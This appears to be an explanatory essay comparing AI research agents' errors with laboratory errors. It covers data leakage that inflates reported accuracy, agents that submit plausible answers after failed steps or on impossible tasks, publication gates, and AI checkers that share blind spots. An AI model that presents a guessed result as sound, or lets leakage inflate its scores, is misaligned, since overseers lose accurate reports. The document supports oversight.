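Data leakage, a common mistake of this kind, occurs when a model learns from information it would not have in real use, such as the answers to its own test. For example, an agent predicting which wells exceed the arsenic limit might replace each well's postcode with the share of wells there that exceed it. If it calculates these shares before setting aside the test wells, the test answers end up in the model's inputs. Each well's own answer makes up only 1 percent of the share in a postcode with 100 wells, but all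 of it in a postcode with one well.

*Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) tested this method with a category of no real predictive value. The leak inflated the score more when each category had fewer cases. The study also compared five kinds of leak with clean runs on the same data, because a leak can reveal anything from the average of the inputs to exact copies of the test cases. A reviewer who writes only "leakage found" therefore leaves out how much the leak matters.

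*Agentic data science solutions often contain methodological failures* (SnipVote, October 2026) summarises a study of agents on 220 data science tasks. Most of the solutions had at least one methodological failure, such as leakage or poor validation, even with stronger models. Reported accuracy also tended to be higher in solutions with leakage. SnipVote is a news digest with AI-written summaries, and it does not give the size of this effect. Still, one would expect leakage to raise reported accuracy, so ranking agents by that measure can favour the faulty ones.

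All nine agents in Kim and colleagues' benchmark of open research problems used held-out data during development, so the problem isn't limited to weak agents. Each did so in one to four of its fifteen papers.

Agents can often repair a leak once someone points it out. *LeakBench* (2026) audits agents that build models of patients' risks. A typical leak would be using a test result from after the moment of prediction. One agent initially passed half of the individual checks. After a verifier named the leaking inputs, the agent removed them and passed every check. However, the verifier had to know what to look for, and experts have not yet calibrated the audit.

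Human researchers had problems with leakage long before agents did, and not every agent error makes an analysis look better than it is. The low hazard ratios in the clinical study made starting vision look less important than it was. But in one Cowork run from the same study, the agent used Python instead of R and split the patients' records into 83,088 rows, where the original analysis had 35,949. This raised the model's concordance, a measure of how well it ranks patients, from 0.749 to 0.867. Someone who saw only the output would have thought that the agent had built a better model.

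### Wrong answers that feed later steps

When an instrument breaks down, the laboratory usually has no number to report. Human-written software often stops with an error message too. Guan and colleagues call this "fail-stop" behavior and contrast it with "fail-open" agents, which produce a neat but wrong output and continue.

In *Crucible* (2026), a test of agents in computational chemistry, DeepSeek-V4-Pro planned eight calculations to find an energy, but its software rejected four. The agent noted that the remaining results were not enough for the method. It then estimated the missing part from a correction for another shape of the molecule and submitted 4.50 kilocalories per mole, twice the reference value. In another case, a tool reported a problem with the chemical formula of an agent's first choice, but the agent still ranked that compound above one with the correct formula. On seven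 tasks with no possible solution, agents submitted an answer in 90 of 98 attempts.

A wrong answer does more damage when other work depends on it. *An AI agent made a tiny drug R&D mistake* (Mukherjee, 2026) describes a chemistry agent that made a small error while looking up whether a molecule had a known side effect on the liver or bile ducts, and kept going. If an agent wrongly clears a molecule at this step, it may never search for a safer one, and every later comparison will include a candidate that should have been dropped, even if the comparison itself is done correctly.

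The chance of at least one error also grows with the number of steps. If each step succeeds with probability p, and no later step corrects an earlier one, the chance that all n succeed is pⁿ. With ten steps at 95 percent each, that chance is about 60 percent.

### A gate before publication

An environmental data repository shows how a check between steps can stop such an error. Guan and colleagues used agents to prepare and publish flood data from 2,452 monitoring stations, covering 1985 to 2024. Publication included assigning DOIs, permanent identifiers that other researchers cite, so a mistake would have been hard to take back.

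The EnviSmart system separates the work into roles, and the agents that prepare the data cannot publish them. The publishing agent can act only after the data pass fixed checks and a person gives any approval the rules require.

One agent used the wrong coordinate fields when it made the station maps, which bunched the stations together in the wrong places. The files had a valid format, so a format check alone would have accepted them. The first spatial check caught the error, which affected all 2,452 stations, before anything was published. The preparing agent found the cause and made five new files, and the publishing agent rechecked the coordinates. The whole repair took 80 minutes.

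A range check can miss coordinates that are plausible but wrong. One of EnviSmart's rules accepts any Florida station with a latitude from 24.5 to 31.0 degrees and a longitude from −87.5 to −79.5. That area is about 720 kilometres from north to south, so a station recorded in the wrong county would pass. Catching the error would require comparing the station's coordinates with the original list.

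The case is good evidence that a gate can stop an error that would otherwise have become permanent. It is weaker evidence of how often gates work, because nobody knows how many errors passed all of them. The project's earlier system, which used one agent under constant human supervision, handled different data, so it is a poor comparison.

### Blind spots that a checker shares

Guan and colleagues also offer, as an illustration, a formula for several layers of checking. If each layer catches a share q of the errors, a share (1 − q)ᵏ passes all k layers. Three layers that each catch 90 percent would let through only 0.1 percent. The formula holds only if the layers miss errors independently of one another.

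Suppose an agent reviews its own report, an AI checker reviews it again, and each misses a share p of the errors. If ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is:

P(both miss) = p² + ρ p(1 − p)

With p = 0.1 and no correlation, both miss 1 percent. With a correlation of 0.5, they miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5 percent. In a set of reports with 200 errors, the difference looks like this:

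| Correlation | Both miss | Errors left out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 2 |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | about 6 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 11 |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | about 16 |
| 1 | 10% | 20 |

Suppose the checker misses 10 percent of errors overall, and its misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the agent's. It will then miss 55 percent of the errors that the agent missed, which are the ones it is there to find.

Adding more AI checkers may not help much. Suppose every AI model misses the same 5 percent of errors, and each independently misses about 5.3 percent of the rest, for a total of 10 percent. Two models together would miss about 5.3 percent of all errors, and a third would lower this only to about 5.0 percent.

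The evidence that models share blind spots is mostly indirect. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, asked 12 models from four providers for hypotheses in two fields of natural science and found that their answers were similar in meaning. They suspect that training on human preferences pushes models towards the same consensus. They also cite an experiment in which one model picked up another's systematic tendency solely from number sequences the other had generated. Models with different names can therefore share a habit if one learned from the other's outputs. But similar hypotheses do not show that the models make the same mistakes, since all 12 could have been right.

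Tests with planted errors address the question more directly. Of Litvak's 100 planted errors in psychology papers, the seven that every AI system missed were all omissions. In the *DiscoveryAgent* example, all three auditors overlooked the same missing warning. If misses were unrelated, the errors that everyone missed would probably be more varied. Neither result gives a value for ρ, so the 0.5 above is only an illustration.

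There is also evidence that a model can find its own errors when it is given a different job. In the flood data project, the preparing agent missed four errors in its own output, but the same model found all four when it worked as an auditor with specific checks to make. However, these errors appear to be known only because an audit caught them, so any error that both roles missed would not have been counted. Rosidi got a worse result with ChatGPT, whose review corrected a row count but approved two wrong conclusions.

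People can also miss the same problems an agent misses. The original eye study treated two eyes from one patient as unrelated, and some of its variables did not meet an assumption of the statistical model. The agent's analyses had the same weaknesses, so comparing its results with the published numbers could not reveal them. When Wu and colleagues later told the agent to test the assumptions, it did so in 17 of 18 runs.

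Laboratories have a milder form of this problem. A second laboratory that uses the same method may also fail to extract old contamination from the soil, but it has its own staff, instruments and calibration, so it is unlikely to repeat the first one's wrong response factor. A second AI model is not so clearly separate from the first, and nobody can tell from its name how much the two have in common.

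### What is easier to check in an agent's work

An agent's errors are in some ways easier to deal with than laboratory or field errors. A reviewer can often rerun an analysis easily, though changing something in the rerun helps more, because an identical one can repeat the same bug. In the eye study, two of the three Cowork runs included the correct 5,978 eyes. A researcher who compared them with the Code runs would have seen the 184-eye discrepancy without knowing which number was right.

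Software can also log every step, whereas a technician may forget to write down that a bottle sat in the sun. EnviSmart keeps the agents' messages, approvals and check results in a database, so someone can look up what happened to a dataset and when. With good records, people can find the exact cause of an error. Wu and colleagues traced the missing eyes to a comparison sign in the code. Once someone finds the faulty line, a program can search for it in every other project that used the agent. By contrast, if benzene evaporated from a bottle, the chemist may never learn how much was lost.

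Finally, a program can check all the results instead of a fraction. This catches even a single wrong result, which a partial check would probably miss, as long as the program can detect that kind of error. EnviSmart's range rule can cover every station, but no fixed rule can determine whether an analysis makes scientific sense. Wu and colleagues had to read the code line by line to judge that, and they warn that the time this takes offsets part of the time the agent saves.

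### The two kinds of error compared

| Property | Laboratory and field errors | AI agents' errors | Evidence about agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common types | Mix-ups, copying errors, wrong units, missing records, selective exclusion | The same | Strong, from several studies |
| Change over time | Mostly gradual drift, which calibration can limit | Sudden changes of method between runs or after an update | Eight runs of one model gave two distinct groups of results |
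| Clustering | By batch, instrument or field crew | Potentially in every project that uses the model | Seven of nine runs left out 184 eyes, but all used one dataset |
| Direction | Up or down, unless someone is cheating | Often towards a better score if the agent selects by score | Leakage went with higher accuracy across 220 tasks; size of the effect unknown |
| After a failed step | Often no result, or a flagged one | Often a plausible result | Answers in 90 of 98 attempts at impossible tasks |
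| Second check | Another laboratory may share the method, but has its own staff and instruments | Another model may share the blind spot | Mostly indirect |
| Repeating the work | Slow and costly, and the water may have changed | Often quick and cheap, but an exact rerun repeats the bug | Strong for data analysis, weaker for long experiments |
| Records | Depend on what people write down | Software can log every step | One detailed case, the flood data |
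| Share of results checked | Often a fraction | All of them, for errors that a program can recognise | Good for formats and ranges, poor for scientific judgement |
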